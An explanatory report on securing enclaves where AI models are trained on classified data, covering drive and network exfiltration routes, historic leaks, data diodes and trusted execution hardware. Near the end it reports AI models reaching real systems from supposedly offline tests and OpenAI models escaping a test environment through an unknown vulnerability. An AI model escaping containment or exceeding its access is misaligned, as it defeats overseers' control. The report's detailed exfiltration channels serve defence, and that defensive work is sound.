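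In 2014 the security researchers Karsten Nohl and Jakob Lell showed that they could reprogram ordinary USB sticks to act as keyboards, an attack they called BadUSB. Blocking USB storage doesn't stop such a device, because the operating system registers it as a keyboard. The device then types commands far faster than a person could, with all the permissions of whoever is logged in. It could loosen a security setting, or copy field reports into a folder whose contents are due to leave the enclave. Such hardware can be cheap and need not look like a storage stick, as the $180 cable in RAND's study shows.

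The storage rule still makes it harder for the false keyboard to carry the files away itself. Administrators can also accept only known keyboards on fixed ports, and require a person to type a random code before a new keyboard works. Under SL5, machines holding protected weights may run only signed software. This rule would block a script that the device typed in, but not harmful commands to programs that are already approved.

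**Remote desktops.** Engineers can do most of their work on a plain terminal that shows the screen of a computer in the server room. The files stay on that computer, and the terminal receives only pictures. Remote-desktop programs usually offer to share the clipboard, local drives, printers and USB devices between the two machines. Administrators have to turn each of these off, or the engineer can copy a report on one machine and paste it on the other.

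A remote desktop can't stop anyone from photographing the screen. Each of the two million field reports in the example is about 3 kilobytes, or roughly one screen of text. Someone taking one photograph every five seconds would need 116 days without a break to capture them all. The remote desktop therefore protects the whole archive quite well, but it can't stop someone from stealing one important report.

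Endpoint monitoring software can record which devices people connect to each machine and which files they copy, and warn a security team about anything unusual. It may catch copying that the other layers allow, such as someone filling an approved drive at three in the morning. On its own, it usually reports copying rather than preventing it. It records nothing if a thief boots the machine from another drive or removes a disk, and an administrator may be able to turn it off.

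### How long copying takes

A fairly fast external drive writes about 400 megabytes a second. Copying the 2-terabyte weights of a trillion-weight model therefore takes

2,000,000 megabytes ÷ 400 megabytes per second = 5,000 seconds, or about 83 minutes.

That is short enough for the theft to fit into a long lunch break, so a security team that reads its alerts the next morning will learn about it roughly half a day too late.

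Drives are not the only way across an air gap. Malicious software can make a computer leak data through radio waves, heat, sound or light to a receiver nearby. Mordechai Guri and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel have measured many such channels. In their experiments heat carried up to 8 bits an hour between adjacent computers, and one radio channel reached about 1,000 bits a second. Here is how that radio channel compares with a drive:

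| What the thief wants | Size | By drive | By radio signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One field report | 3 KB | Under a second | 24 seconds |
| All the field reports | 6 GB | 15 seconds | 18 months |
| An adapter | 8 GB | 20 seconds | 2 years |
| The final weights | 2 TB | 83 minutes | 507 years |
| A full checkpoint | 14 TB | 9.7 hours | 3,500 years |

These signals are impractical for stealing a large model, but they could carry a password, an encryption key or a few valuable reports. The thief also has to get software into the enclave and place a receiver within range, which is often a few metres. Shielding, distance and the ban on phones make this harder. Removable drives are a more urgent problem for most enclaves.

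The table also shows that a fast alarm response can protect the model but not the data. If a burglar sets off the alarm as he starts copying and the guards arrive five minutes later, he will have copied 120 gigabytes. That is 6% of the weights but 20 times the size of the entire report archive. The data therefore have to be encrypted or out of reach before he gets in.

### Authorised transfers

An enclave can ban removable media entirely only if it has another way to bring in software and send out results. Guarded network links and one-way devices can handle some of these transfers. Enclaves usually assign the rest to a few named people, whom the US military calls data transfer agents, and block removable media for everyone else.

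Suppose the agency wants to move its 8-gigabyte adapter to another classified network. The engineer submits a request with the file's name, its destination, the reason for the transfer and the file's hash, a short value computed from the file that changes if anyone alters it. If the owner of the field reports approves, a transfer agent who doesn't work on the project signs out a registered, encrypted drive from a safe. At a dedicated transfer station, one of the few machines with a working port, she recalculates the hash and scans the file for malicious code, secret labels and forbidden file types. A second person checks the file and destination against the request, and both sign. The station encrypts the file, writes it to the drive and logs the drive's serial number, the hash, the time and both names.

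The drive and its key travel separately. At the destination, staff scan the file again and compare its hash with the one on the request. They then wipe the drive and return it, or destroy it. The agency then closes the entry in its register. An entry that stays open means a drive is missing, which somebody should notice within a day or so.

Files coming in follow the same path in reverse, but the drive should stay inside. US practice is to treat a writable drive as secret once it has been connected to a secret system, because nobody can be sure what the system wrote to it. Write-once discs work well for small deliveries, since staff can read one and then shred it.

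The procedure is good at stopping a lone thief and catching mistakes. Encryption protects a drive that a courier loses, but not from the people who hold the key. Scanning finds known malicious code and readable text, and the two signatures show that the right file went to the right place. Neither the scan nor the signatures show that an adapter was safe to send, because that requires a separate review of the model.

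The two-person check also suits occasional transfers better than frequent ones. This is a concern for the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which limits how much data can leave by network from the innermost part of a Red Zone, where the protected weights are, and requires larger transfers to go on encrypted physical media "with appropriate physical safeguards". A company training one model at two sites might have to send drives between them every day. The standard mentions daily exchanges of training updates as a speculative example, and it lists as unsettled whether any long-distance network link can be secure enough against a state.

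The exception makes sense for moving a model between two guarded buildings. It also means drives big enough to hold the entire model routinely pass through the door, so the safety of the weights depends on the couriers, the register and the people who hold the keys. The March 2026 draft leaves most of this unspecified. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, so it includes no controls from NIST's media-protection family, which contains MP-7. The drafters plan to base the full version on the government's Impact Level 6 rules.

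### How OpenAI's model reached Los Alamos

In the best-documented delivery of a leading AI model to a classified site, the model's weights were carried in by hand. In May 2025 an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, with armed security and locked metal briefcases. The briefcases held the weights of o3, then one of the company's most advanced models, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. Staff installed the model on Venado, a supercomputer with more than 2,500 Nvidia chips that each combine a CPU and a GPU.

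Venado was moving to a classified network at about the same time. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (2025) described the move as under way on 15 May, while Vox dates it to August. By 28 August the machine was on that network and running o3, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). The network has no connection to the internet. Scientists at Los Alamos and two other weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, share the system and reach it from their desktop computers.

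The briefcases protected OpenAI's model on its way into the laboratory, but they didn't protect the laboratory's secrets. Vox describes the records of more than 1,000 US nuclear tests as training data for AI, but doesn't report that anyone has trained o3 on them. If the laboratory did so, OpenAI could no longer simply take the model back, because its weights might contain secrets from those records.

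Several unclassified research projects also lost access to Venado because of the move. This was one reason the laboratory planned two new supercomputers, one for weapons research and one for less sensitive science. An organization that trains AI in an enclave may similarly need duplicate hardware outside it for any work that isn't secret.

Los Alamos keeps some of its most sensitive nuclear data on removable magnetic tapes in a robotic library because this is safer than keeping it on an accessible network. A network intruder cannot reach a tape on a shelf, although someone in the room could pick it up.

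### Four breaches that tested the rules

In 2008 someone plugged an infected flash drive into a US military laptop at a base in the Middle East. The program on it, known as agent.btz, spread through military networks, including classified ones, and copied itself to other drives that people carried to more machines. William Lynn later wrote, while deputy defence secretary, that a foreign intelligence agency had put the program on the drive. The clean-up took about 14 months.

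In November 2008 the military suspended the use of removable media. In February 2010 it allowed approved, government-owned drives again as a last resort. The ban was a blunt but reasonable way to stop the infection from spreading. It was hard to sustain because units with poor connections relied on drives for everyday work. Operating-system rules that refuse unknown drives would have stopped the first infection. A scanning station might have missed it, since scanners are much better at finding known malware than new malware.

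Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, got around the restrictions on flash drives by using discs. In early 2010 Manning brought in rewritable CDs, at least one labelled as Lady Gaga's music, and filled them with files from the secret network. WikiLeaks received more than 700,000 documents. Manning worked in a SCIF, with a clearance and legitimate access, in a unit where people played music at work and used discs for backups. A USB ban didn't cover discs, but SC-41, which covers disc drives as well as ports, would have applied if someone had correctly specified which devices to disable and on which computers.

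The Pentagon then disabled writing to removable media on most computers on the secret network. Officials told Congress in 2011 that about 12% of the computers could still write to removable media for operational reasons, under strict controls such as shared stations that two people had to operate. These controls are similar to the transfer-agent system.

Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency in Hawaii, took a very large number of secret files in 2012 and 2013. US officials told reporters that he had used a thumb drive. In his memoir, *Permanent Record* (2019), he describes memory cards small enough to hide under a tile of a Rubik's cube. The agency already restricted removable media, but Snowden had worked as a systems administrator, and administrators often need exceptions for their work.

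The agency's director, Keith Alexander, responded by requiring two people for sensitive administrative work. But in 2016 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the agency still didn't consistently lock its server racks. The engineers who run a training cluster are in a similar position to Snowden's. They can turn off monitoring, handle disks and explain away large copies, so the two-person rule should start with them.

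Jack Teixeira, a computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, leaked secret intelligence without using a removable drive. He posted it to a chat group on Discord, a messaging service for gamers. At first he typed up what he had read at work. Later he printed documents, took them home and photographed them. He was arrested in April 2023 and sentenced to 15 years in prison in 2024.

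All five USB layers could have worked on Teixeira's computer without stopping him. Air Force investigators found that he was sometimes alone on night shifts, that nobody monitored what people printed, and that supervisors had seen him taking notes on intelligence months earlier. Requiring two people in the room, searching bags and logging every printed page would have helped. NIST has a separate control, PE-5, for access to printers and their output.

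Teixeira could also read far more than his job maintaining computers required. An AI enclave can restrict reading more tightly than an intelligence unit can, because most training engineers never have to read the reports. It can leave printers out of the room and give engineers error rates and invented sample records instead. Only the few people who clean the data or check the model's answers need to see the real text.

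## Closing the network: default-deny rules, private clouds and one-way links

A thief can copy files over a network from another continent, without having to get past a guard. But an enclave usually needs some connection, if only to bring in software and send results to another classified network. The options range from a list of permitted addresses to no connection at all. Stricter separation makes theft harder but slows everyday work.

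### Allowlists and proxies

A well-configured firewall blocks all traffic except what someone has approved. NIST lists this rule as SC-7(5) in its catalogue, among the controls on network boundaries. The approved addresses for traffic leaving the enclave form an outbound allowlist. For outside telecommunications services, NIST also requires a recorded reason for every exception and regular reviews to remove exceptions that are no longer needed.

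Training jobs tend to have long allowlists because their code depends on many outside packages. Microsoft's Azure cloud has a mode that permits only approved outgoing traffic. *Workspace Managed Virtual Network Isolation* lists addresses that customers commonly add, such as pypi.org for Python packages, and warns that any added rule may increase the risk of a leak. Administrators who choose this mode can't go back to unrestricted access, but they can keep adding addresses.

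An ordinary allowlist checks where traffic is going but not what it contains, so a thief can send data out through an approved address where she can store files. Microsoft's *Azure Machine Learning data exfiltration prevention* judges a destination by whether a malicious insider could write to it, and so considers Azure's login service safe and general cloud storage unsafe. By this test, one of Microsoft's own examples looks risky. For customers who use models from Hugging Face, it suggests allowing every address that ends in docker.io, where anyone can open an account and upload files. An agency would do better to keep its own copies of approved packages inside the enclave and leave such addresses off the list.

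A proxy is a server that contacts outside addresses on behalf of the machines inside. It can log each request, block particular pages, and allow downloads but not uploads. Most web traffic is encrypted, so a proxy that doesn't decrypt it can detect little more than the site's name and the amount of data. A thief can get around a ban on uploads by putting stolen text into the web address of a download request.

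Data can also leave through name lookups, which are easy to overlook. Before a computer contacts a website, it looks up the site's numerical address in the domain name system (DNS). If the name ends in a domain that the thief owns, the lookup eventually reaches her server. Her program can put about 145 bytes of encoded data into each name, so a 3-kilobyte field report needs about 20 lookups. A firewall that blocks all web traffic may still let these lookups through, so the enclave's own DNS server should refuse to look up any name that isn't on the allowlist.

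### Private segments and a stranger's storage account

A private network segment is a group of machines with no route to the internet. Firewalls between segments usually check the addresses and type of the traffic, and some also check its format. The weak points are services that several segments share, such as storage, name lookups and system management. For example, all the customers in a region may share the same cloud storage service.

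Suppose the agency first tries its training code on unclassified reports in the commercial cloud of Amazon Web Services (AWS). It uses SageMaker, a service that runs each job in one or more containers (packages holding a program and its libraries). According to AWS's *Run Training and Inference Containers in Internet-Free Mode* (2026), these containers can reach the internet by default, so a malicious library could send the training data to an outside computer.

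The agency moves the job to a private segment without an internet route. The job then can't reach the reports either, because they are in S3, Amazon's storage service. The engineers add a private endpoint, a connection from the segment to S3 that stays within Amazon's network. AWS's *Give SageMaker AI Training Jobs Access to Resources in Your Amazon VPC* explains that the endpoint's default policy allows any user or service in the segment full access to S3. S3 also stores other customers' files, so the endpoint leads to their accounts too.

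A malicious supplier can open an S3 account in a few minutes and hide its access key in a library. When the job runs, the library reads the field reports with the job's permissions, then uses the supplier's key to save a copy in her account. At 10 gigabits a second, copying the 6-gigabyte archive takes about 5 seconds. The transfer never crosses the internet, and in the traffic records it looks much like a job saving a checkpoint. Microsoft warns of the same risk in Azure.

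The agency can close this route with a stricter endpoint policy. AWS recommends allowing a request only if the identity making it and the storage it targets both belong to the customer's organisation. AWS's *Perimeter overview* warns against checking only that the two have the same owner, because a thief who uses her own key to write to her own storage would pass that test.

| Whose key | Whose storage | Default policy | Owners must match | Both must be the agency's |
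|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency's | Agency's | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Agency's | Thief's | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| Thief's | Thief's | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |

The case in the second row is possible because a thief can set her own storage to accept files from the agency's identities. Azure has a similar control, the service endpoint policy, which lists the storage accounts that machines in a segment may use.

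The strict policy usually needs exceptions. SageMaker, for example, keeps some ready-made models in storage that Amazon owns, and the agency may exchange files with a partner. AWS advises tying a partner's exception to both the partner's account number and the name of its storage container. Otherwise, if the partner deletes the container, a stranger could create one with the same name and receive the files. The agency should also make exceptions read-only wherever it can.

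File names can also carry data out, though less of it. AWS's *Preventing data exfiltration in a private VPC* warns that its example policy doesn't restrict administrative features such as notifications and inventories, which can send file names to other accounts. S3 allows names of up to 1,024 bytes, so a thief could fit a whole field report into three of them. The thief would also need permission to set up a notification or inventory, and AWS suggests blocking such operations explicitly.

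SageMaker also has a stricter setting called network isolation, which blocks all outgoing connections from the containers except to other containers in the same job. The containers also get no AWS credentials, so SageMaker itself fetches the training data and uploads the results. This seems the best choice for sensitive data, although two of Amazon's ready-made containers don't support it. Even then, the malicious library can hide the reports in the output folder, which SageMaker uploads.

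### One-way links

A data diode is a hardware link that carries data in only one direction. In a common design, a fibre-optic cable has a light source at one end and a light sensor at the other. The receiving side has no light source, so no stolen password or software error can make it send anything back.

A training enclave's diode should point inwards. At 10 gigabits a second, the 2-terabyte base model takes about 27 minutes to enter. A malicious library can get in the same way, because a diode doesn't inspect what it carries, but the library can't send data back through the diode.

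Ordinary network transfers rely on the receiver to confirm that each piece has arrived. A diode blocks these confirmations, so a computer on the sending side generates substitutes, and the sender adds redundant data to let the receiver repair small losses. After a large loss, an operator has to notice and resend the file.

Power stations often point a data diode outwards so that they can publish readings without letting anyone send commands in. In a training enclave, this setup would protect the machines from outside attack but would not stop data from leaving. An 8-gigabyte adapter could be sent out through a 1-gigabit-per-second diode in 64 seconds.

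Some products sold as one-way links depend on software rules that an administrator can change, so buyers should ask whether the hardware enforces the direction. Staff can also undo the protection by adding a second one-way link in the opposite direction for convenience, which gives an intruder a two-way connection.

### Cross-domain solutions

The agency will eventually want to send something out, perhaps a table of error rates for engineers on an unclassified network. It can do this through a cross-domain solution, a device that inspects data and passes what its rules allow between networks of different classification. Many of these devices contain diodes. In the United States, an office at the National Security Agency sets requirements for them and keeps a list of approved ones.

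To send the table, an engineer submits it to the device, which compares it with a template of permitted columns and values and searches it for classification labels and forbidden words. The device then builds a new file from only the permitted contents, leaving out hidden comments, attachments and code. For sensitive transfers, it holds the new file until a person approves it.

This works best for short messages in a rigid format, and even those can carry hidden data. Suppose the device accepts one error figure per training step, written to four decimal places. Malicious training code could report the first two decimals correctly and use the last two to carry stolen text. Two digits hold about 6.6 bits, so sending a field report would take about 3,600 figures, which a long run easily produces. Rounding every figure to two decimals at the device would remove this channel.

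Weights are much harder to inspect, because almost any number is a valid weight. The device can only confirm that a file contains the expected number of weights and no executable code.

A cross-domain solution can fail if an attacker takes over the device through a flaw in the software that reads complicated files, or if staff keep adding permitted formats until the rules are too broad. The device could also break down. NIST's SC-7(18) requires that a breakdown never cause an unauthorised release, so in practice the traffic has to stop.

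An inward diode is better at keeping secrets in than a cross-domain solution, because it blocks all outgoing data, while a cross-domain solution is designed to let some through. Many security engineers would still rank cross-domain solutions above diodes because they inspect content.

### Air gaps

An air-gapped enclave has no network connection to the outside, so it is safe from most remote attacks, but one forgotten cable can reconnect it. A technician may connect a phone to download a missing driver, or a contractor may plug one laptop into both networks. Where a secret network and an ordinary one share a wiring closet, someone may plug a cable into the wrong panel. To prevent this, SC-7(14) recommends clearly marked and physically separate cable trays and panels, with locks or other access controls.

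Air-gapped machines also tend to get software updates late, so an intruder who reaches them, perhaps with an infected drive, may find flaws that were fixed elsewhere months earlier.

Suppliers use "air-gapped" more loosely. Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, last reviewed in April 2026, lists virtual private networks, interconnects and gateways for outgoing traffic among the product's approved features. The product needs no connection to the internet or to Google's public cloud, but a customer can evidently connect it to other networks. A buyer should therefore ask which networks an air-gapped cloud is separate from, and who could connect it to them.

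### Cloud regions for secret data

The US Defense Department sorts cloud services into impact levels. Level 5 covers sensitive but unclassified data and unclassified systems important to national security. The provider must separate government customers from other customers, but the service can connect to the department's unclassified network, which has guarded links to the internet. Level 6, for secret data, requires dedicated equipment, and the service connects to the department's secret network. Top secret work needs separate approval.

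The Defense Information Systems Agency grants each provider a provisional authorisation for a specific list of services. An agency that builds on those services must still approve its own system. The three largest cloud companies offer services at all these levels.

| Provider | Level 5 | Level 6 | Top secret | Some government users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | AWS GovCloud | AWS Secret Region | AWS Top Secret regions | The CIA and other US intelligence agencies; reportedly Britain's GCHQ, MI5 and MI6 |
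| Microsoft | Azure Government | Azure Government Secret | Azure Government Top Secret | US military and intelligence agencies |
| Google | Google Distributed Cloud | The same product, since May 2025 | The same product, since April 2024 | US Navy, UK Ministry of Defence, NATO |

Amazon opened its first top secret region in 2014, and Microsoft followed in 2021. Google's top secret approval came later and, according to Washington Technology's *Google is now authorized to host classified data in the cloud* (2024), immediately made it more competitive with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. A year later, Palmer's *Google Distributed Cloud (GDC) & GDC air-gapped appliance achieve DoD Impact Level 6* (2025) announced Google's secret-level approval for defence work. That approval also covers a portable version that can work indefinitely without a connection.

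Google's recent contracts outside the United States use the same air-gapped product. In September 2025, Google won a contract to run secret workloads for the UK Ministry of Defence, according to The Stack. Ten weeks later, NATO's communications agency chose Google for the alliance's Joint Analysis, Training and Education Centre, according to Google Cloud (2025). The centre draws lessons from Russia's war against Ukraine, and the "training" in its name refers to training people.

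A provider can be authorised without offering everything needed to train a large model on secret data. Google's level 6 list includes servers with AI chips, programming notebooks, machine-learning pipelines and finished Gemini models. It has no separate entry for training, though an agency could probably build a training job from these parts.

### What the provider's staff can reach

Palmer describes Google's isolated platform as "physically located and managed by Google", so the air gap blocks outsiders but not Google. Google's technicians handle the servers and disks, and its administrators run the software that starts each customer's jobs. Disk encryption isn't enough to protect the data, because they must be readable in memory during training, and a sufficiently privileged administrator could copy them there unless the processor prevents it.

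Governments deal with this mainly by vetting people. Level 5 generally limits access to US citizens and permanent residents, and level 6 requires US citizens with security clearances. An agency should also find out which administrators can log in to running machines, whether they need the agency's approval each time, and where the logs of their work go.

Vetting can fail when the vetted person doesn't understand the work. In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems at levels 4 and 5. The engineers passed instructions to "digital escorts" in the United States, who had clearances but often lacked the technical skill to judge the commands they were entering. Microsoft said within days that it had stopped using China-based engineers for this work. The case didn't involve the secret cloud, but any provider that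 needs outside experts to repair secret systems could have the same problem.

### Traffic inside the cluster

The controls described so far mostly guard the boundary between an enclave and the outside. Conventional security would add checks between groups of machines inside it, but AI training makes these difficult. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), by the US think tank Foundation for American Innovation, examined widely used security standards, including NIST's catalogue and ISO/IEC 27001, and found that they were not designed for AI training. It stresses that the standards work well in the environments they were meant for, and that many of their controls still apply.

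One gap is in the networks between accelerators, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in training. When thousands of accelerators train one model, they constantly exchange the weight adjustments each has calculated. A cluster of 1,000 accelerators, each with a 400-gigabit network link, can move 400 terabits a second, but even the largest commercial firewalls inspect only about one or two terabits a second. The foundation found that these networks have no points where anyone could inspect traffic or enforce a rule. Many also let one machine write directly into another's memory, which bypasses the operating system and any monitoring software running in it.

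An agency should therefore treat a whole training cluster as a single trusted area. Projects with different clearances shouldn't run on the same cluster at the same time, and staff should wipe the accelerators' memory between projects. Guo and Tomlinson (2026) warn in the NIST draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* that the next user may otherwise be able to read data left in this memory.

The baseboard management controller, a small computer that administrators use to repair a server remotely, is another weak point. It runs independently of the operating system, so malicious code planted there can survive a complete reinstallation. These controllers share a management network, so an attacker who takes over one may be able to reach hundreds of others. The foundation recommends giving this network the strictest protection in the building. A support line from this network to the manufacturer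 would leave the enclave open even if its firewall were perfect.

Checkpoints are the third main gap. The foundation found that existing standards don't sufficiently cover who may access checkpoints or how to detect changes to them. It recommends treating checkpoint storage as a highly privileged system. For the agency, that would mean guarding the folder with the 14-terabyte checkpoints at least as closely as the original reports.

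Responding to an alarm is also expensive. At $2 per accelerator-hour, disconnecting a cluster of 10,000 accelerators for one day wastes $480,000 of computing time. A security team that has to argue for disconnection during an incident will probably act too late, so the agency should decide beforehand who may stop a run and on what evidence.

The foundation's study covers data centres with a single owner and a single user, so it is a conservative starting point for the Pentagon's plan, where a company's model and the government's data share the same machines. The foundation suggests starting with NIST's controls for high-impact systems and adding requirements for AI training. Guo and Tomlinson, writing five months later, agree that the field lacks established standards. Their draft is an early step towards a standard, but it leaves out buildings, staff and power systems. NIST's guidelines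 also don't automatically apply to classified systems.

Training across several sites weakens the boundary further. Guo and Tomlinson point out that it exposes internal networks to long-distance links, where attackers can try to intercept traffic. For now, an agency with secret data should keep each training run in one building if the model fits there.

### Testing whether the enclave is closed

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its Claude models reached real companies' systems from test environments that were supposed to be offline. An outside partner, Irregular, built the tests. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

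Neither company knew about the open connection until Anthropic reviewed its records in July, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic found one of the cases, from January, only in August because its initial search of about 141,000 test runs had missed some with internet access. The runs behind the four incidents each lasted about 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic concluded that checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the logs in real time would have helped.

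These test environments held no secret data, and an accredited enclave would normally get closer scrutiny. But an ordinary misunderstanding between two organisations caused the error, and a ministry, a cloud provider and an AI company could easily have a similar one, each assuming that another had closed the connection.

NIST's SC-7(10) requires an organisation to prevent data from leaving without permission and to test whether data can still get out. The organisation chooses how often to run these tests, so it could comply by running one every few years. NIST leaves SC-7(10) out of its standard set of controls for high-impact systems, so an agency that starts from that set, as the foundation recommends, has to add the control itself.

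The agency could run such a test in the following way before any field reports arrive:

1. The testers set up a server, a domain and a cloud storage account outside the enclave.
2. They open one route on purpose and send a harmless marked file through it. If the server doesn't record the file, the test is broken, and a broken test can look exactly like a closed enclave.
3. They close that route and submit a test program as an ordinary training job, with the same permissions as a real one.
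4. The program tries to send the file to the server by name and by numerical address, over both the old and the new version of the internet protocol. Administrators sometimes write firewall rules for only one of them.
5. It looks up names in the testers' domain and tries to save the file in their storage account, first with the job's credentials and then with their own.
6. The testers repeat the attempts from an engineer's workstation, a storage server and the management network.
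7. They check what has arrived outside, and whether anyone inside noticed.

The last check can reveal two failures. If a file gets out, the agency has to close the route it took. If the attempts fail but raise no alarm, the agency's security team would probably also miss a real thief trying one route after another. NIST recommends watching for unusual amounts or types of traffic, and for the small, regular messages that malicious software sends to its owner.

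The agency should repeat the test after every change to the network, because a single new firewall rule can invalidate the previous result. It could also run a small program that tries the forbidden routes every hour and raises an alarm if one works. In the January case, this might have cut the delay from seven months to an hour.

Such tests can find a route left open, but they are unlikely to find a flaw nobody knows about. OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment in July 2026 by exploiting a previously unknown software vulnerability. An agency can lower this risk by putting as little complicated software as possible on the boundary, which is a good reason to use a simple inward diode wherever nothing has to come out.

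## Protecting data inside the processor

Encrypting the field reports on disk and on the network doesn't protect them during training, because they and the weights have to be readable in memory. Anyone who controls the server's operating system can copy both, and so can anyone who controls the hypervisor, the software that divides one server into several virtual machines.

Homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it, would close this gap in theory. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a guide to running finished AI models on machines that someone else controls, describes it as too immature for models of today's size. The practical alternative is a TEE, in which the processor encrypts the protected program's memory with keys that the operating system and hypervisor never receive, and decrypts the data only inside the chip. The processor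 also disables debugging tools that could read that memory.

Intel's older TEE, SGX, protects a single program. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, which suits AI training better because a job needs an operating system, drivers and hundreds of libraries. But all this software then runs inside the protected area, where a flaw in any of it could expose the reports.

### From startup to encrypted output

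Suppose the hypothetical agency rents a server and wants to keep its two million reports from the provider. The job could run like this:

1. Engineers build an image, a file that contains the virtual machine's operating system, training program and libraries but no secrets. The agency and the AI company both read the source code. Each then builds the image separately and checks that the two results are identical, so neither has to trust the other's copy. They record the value that a correct startup should produce.
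2. The server starts the image with a measured boot. Before any piece of software starts, the piece before it computes its hash and adds that to a protected register: new value = hash(old value + hash of the next piece). Software can add to the register but can't set it to a chosen value, so a change to any piece changes the final value.
3. The virtual machine creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. It then asks the processor for an attestation document, which contains the register's value and the public key. The processor signs the document with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
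4. The agency's key service checks the signature and compares the value with the one on record. If both are right, it takes the key that unlocks the field reports, encrypts it with the virtual machine's public key and sends it over. Nobody without the private key can open it.
5. The virtual machine copies in the encrypted reports, decrypts them in protected memory and trains the adapter.
6. It encrypts the adapter before writing it to disk, so the provider stores a file it can't read.

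Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a similar sequence for running models, in which the key service passes the attestation document to a separate verification service. That service may forward the evidence about the GPUs to Nvidia. An air-gapped enclave can't contact Nvidia, so it needs a way to check that evidence on site.

The AI company can also run a key service and release the key to its base model on the same terms. The company's model and the agency's data could then be decrypted together only on a machine running a program that both sides had approved. This would remove much of the mutual distrust in the Pentagon's plan. But the adapter is derived from both the model and the data, so the two sides have to agree beforehand who receives its key.

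### Where key release can fail

The scheme is only as secure as the key service. The simplest choice is to use the cloud provider's, but someone who takes over the customer's administrator account could then edit the access policy and get the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two alternatives that are harder to build: a service on the owner's machine, or one inside the TEE. For the top two of its five security levels, RAND calls for the keys to model weights to be generated and stored inside a TEE, which in effect requires the key service to be there too.

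If engineers replace a flawed image but leave its value on the approved list, an attacker can start the old image, exploit the flaw and still receive the key. The agency therefore has to remove an image's value from the list as soon as it retires the image. It also has to refuse keys to any virtual machine running in debug mode, because an attacker can read its memory.

The guide excludes training from its scope, and training is harder to fit into this scheme. A program that runs finished models can be generic and may seldom change, so a thorough audit stays valid for a long time. But engineers change training code constantly, and every change produces a new value that both sides have to approve. A sensible compromise would be to experiment on invented reports outside the TEE, then freeze and audit the code before the real run.

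### Extending the protection to GPUs

A TEE on the main processor covers only a small part of an AI job because GPUs do most of the arithmetic. The reports and weights travel to the GPUs over PCIe, the standard link between a processor and its add-on cards.

If a GPU has no protection of its own, the server can reserve it for one protected virtual machine. The data then cross the link to the GPU unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this arrangement isn't completely secure. A GPU with its own protection can decrypt data internally, block outside access to its memory and sign attestation documents. In the strongest version, the data's owner encrypts them so that only the GPU can decrypt them, and the server forwards them without being able to read them.

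Nvidia's GPUs fall between these two designs. They have their own protected mode, but it also needs a TEE on the host's processor. The driver inside that TEE handles the data unencrypted, then encrypts them and puts them in shared memory. The GPU collects the data from there and decrypts them. An attacker who breaks the host's TEE can therefore access the data before they reach the GPU.

Nvidia GPUs in the same server usually exchange data over a fast link called NVLink. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted, so protected data must take a slower route through the host. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, encrypts NVLink traffic.

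Some designs avoid needing protected GPUs by keeping a few secrets in a TEE and sending disguised calculations to an ordinary GPU. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes an attack that broke a widely used version of this approach and recovered one layer's secrets from an 8-billion-weight model in about six minutes. For classified data, full protection on the GPU seems the only reasonable choice.

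### What Blackwell lacks

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires chips that protect a model even if an attacker controls the host or physically attacks the hardware. Blackwell chips meet only part of this requirement.

| What the standard requires | What it protects against | Nvidia's Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted links between GPUs | Someone tapping the connections | Encrypts NVLink |
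| A GPU that controls which of its memory the host can read | A hijacked host | Relies on the host processor's TEE |
| A GPU that checks the signature on all the code it runs | Unapproved programs | Relies on the host processor's TEE |
| Tamper protection wherever data are unencrypted | Someone who opens the machine | Nvidia's threat model excludes physical attacks |
| A block on harmful combinations of approved operations | A host that assembles a leak from harmless steps | No mechanism |

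The standard also requires the GPU to cut off the host's access to a region of memory before decrypting data there, and to finish encrypting the data again before restoring access. Each GPU needs a permanent identity key, set during manufacture, and GPUs must check one another's identity without relying on the host. If a chip detects tampering, it might erase its secrets.

Two remedies might stop harmful combinations of operations. The GPU's firmware could check that operations run in an approved order, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that also doesn't require trusting the host's processor. Alternatively, engineers could merge many small operations into a few large ones and verify that these leak nothing, alone or together. The second approach wouldn't need the chip maker's help, but it would make the software harder to write.

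The drafters want AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They warn that new chip features take years to develop, and they leave open whether suitable chips will arrive in time. An agency that buys hardware now has to make up for the missing features with a well-protected host and a guarded room.

### What it costs to train this way

For *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) trained models on one server with eight Blackwell B200 GPUs, with the protection on and then off. Both work at Confidential.ai, which presumably has an interest in showing that the technology is affordable. Still, their method is sound because they used the same machine and changed only the protection.

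An earlier study, *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025), found far higher overhead. Nvidia hadn't yet released drivers for protected training on several GPUs, so the team emulated the encryption in software. They could check the emulation against a real protected H100 only for single-GPU training.

| Study | Model | Hardware | Time per training step with protection |
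|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 41 billion weights, 16-bit arithmetic | 8 B200s | 13% longer (15.8 seconds instead of 13.95) |
| Asad and Grunseid | The same model, 8-bit arithmetic | 8 B200s | 24% longer (18.0 seconds instead of 14.5) |
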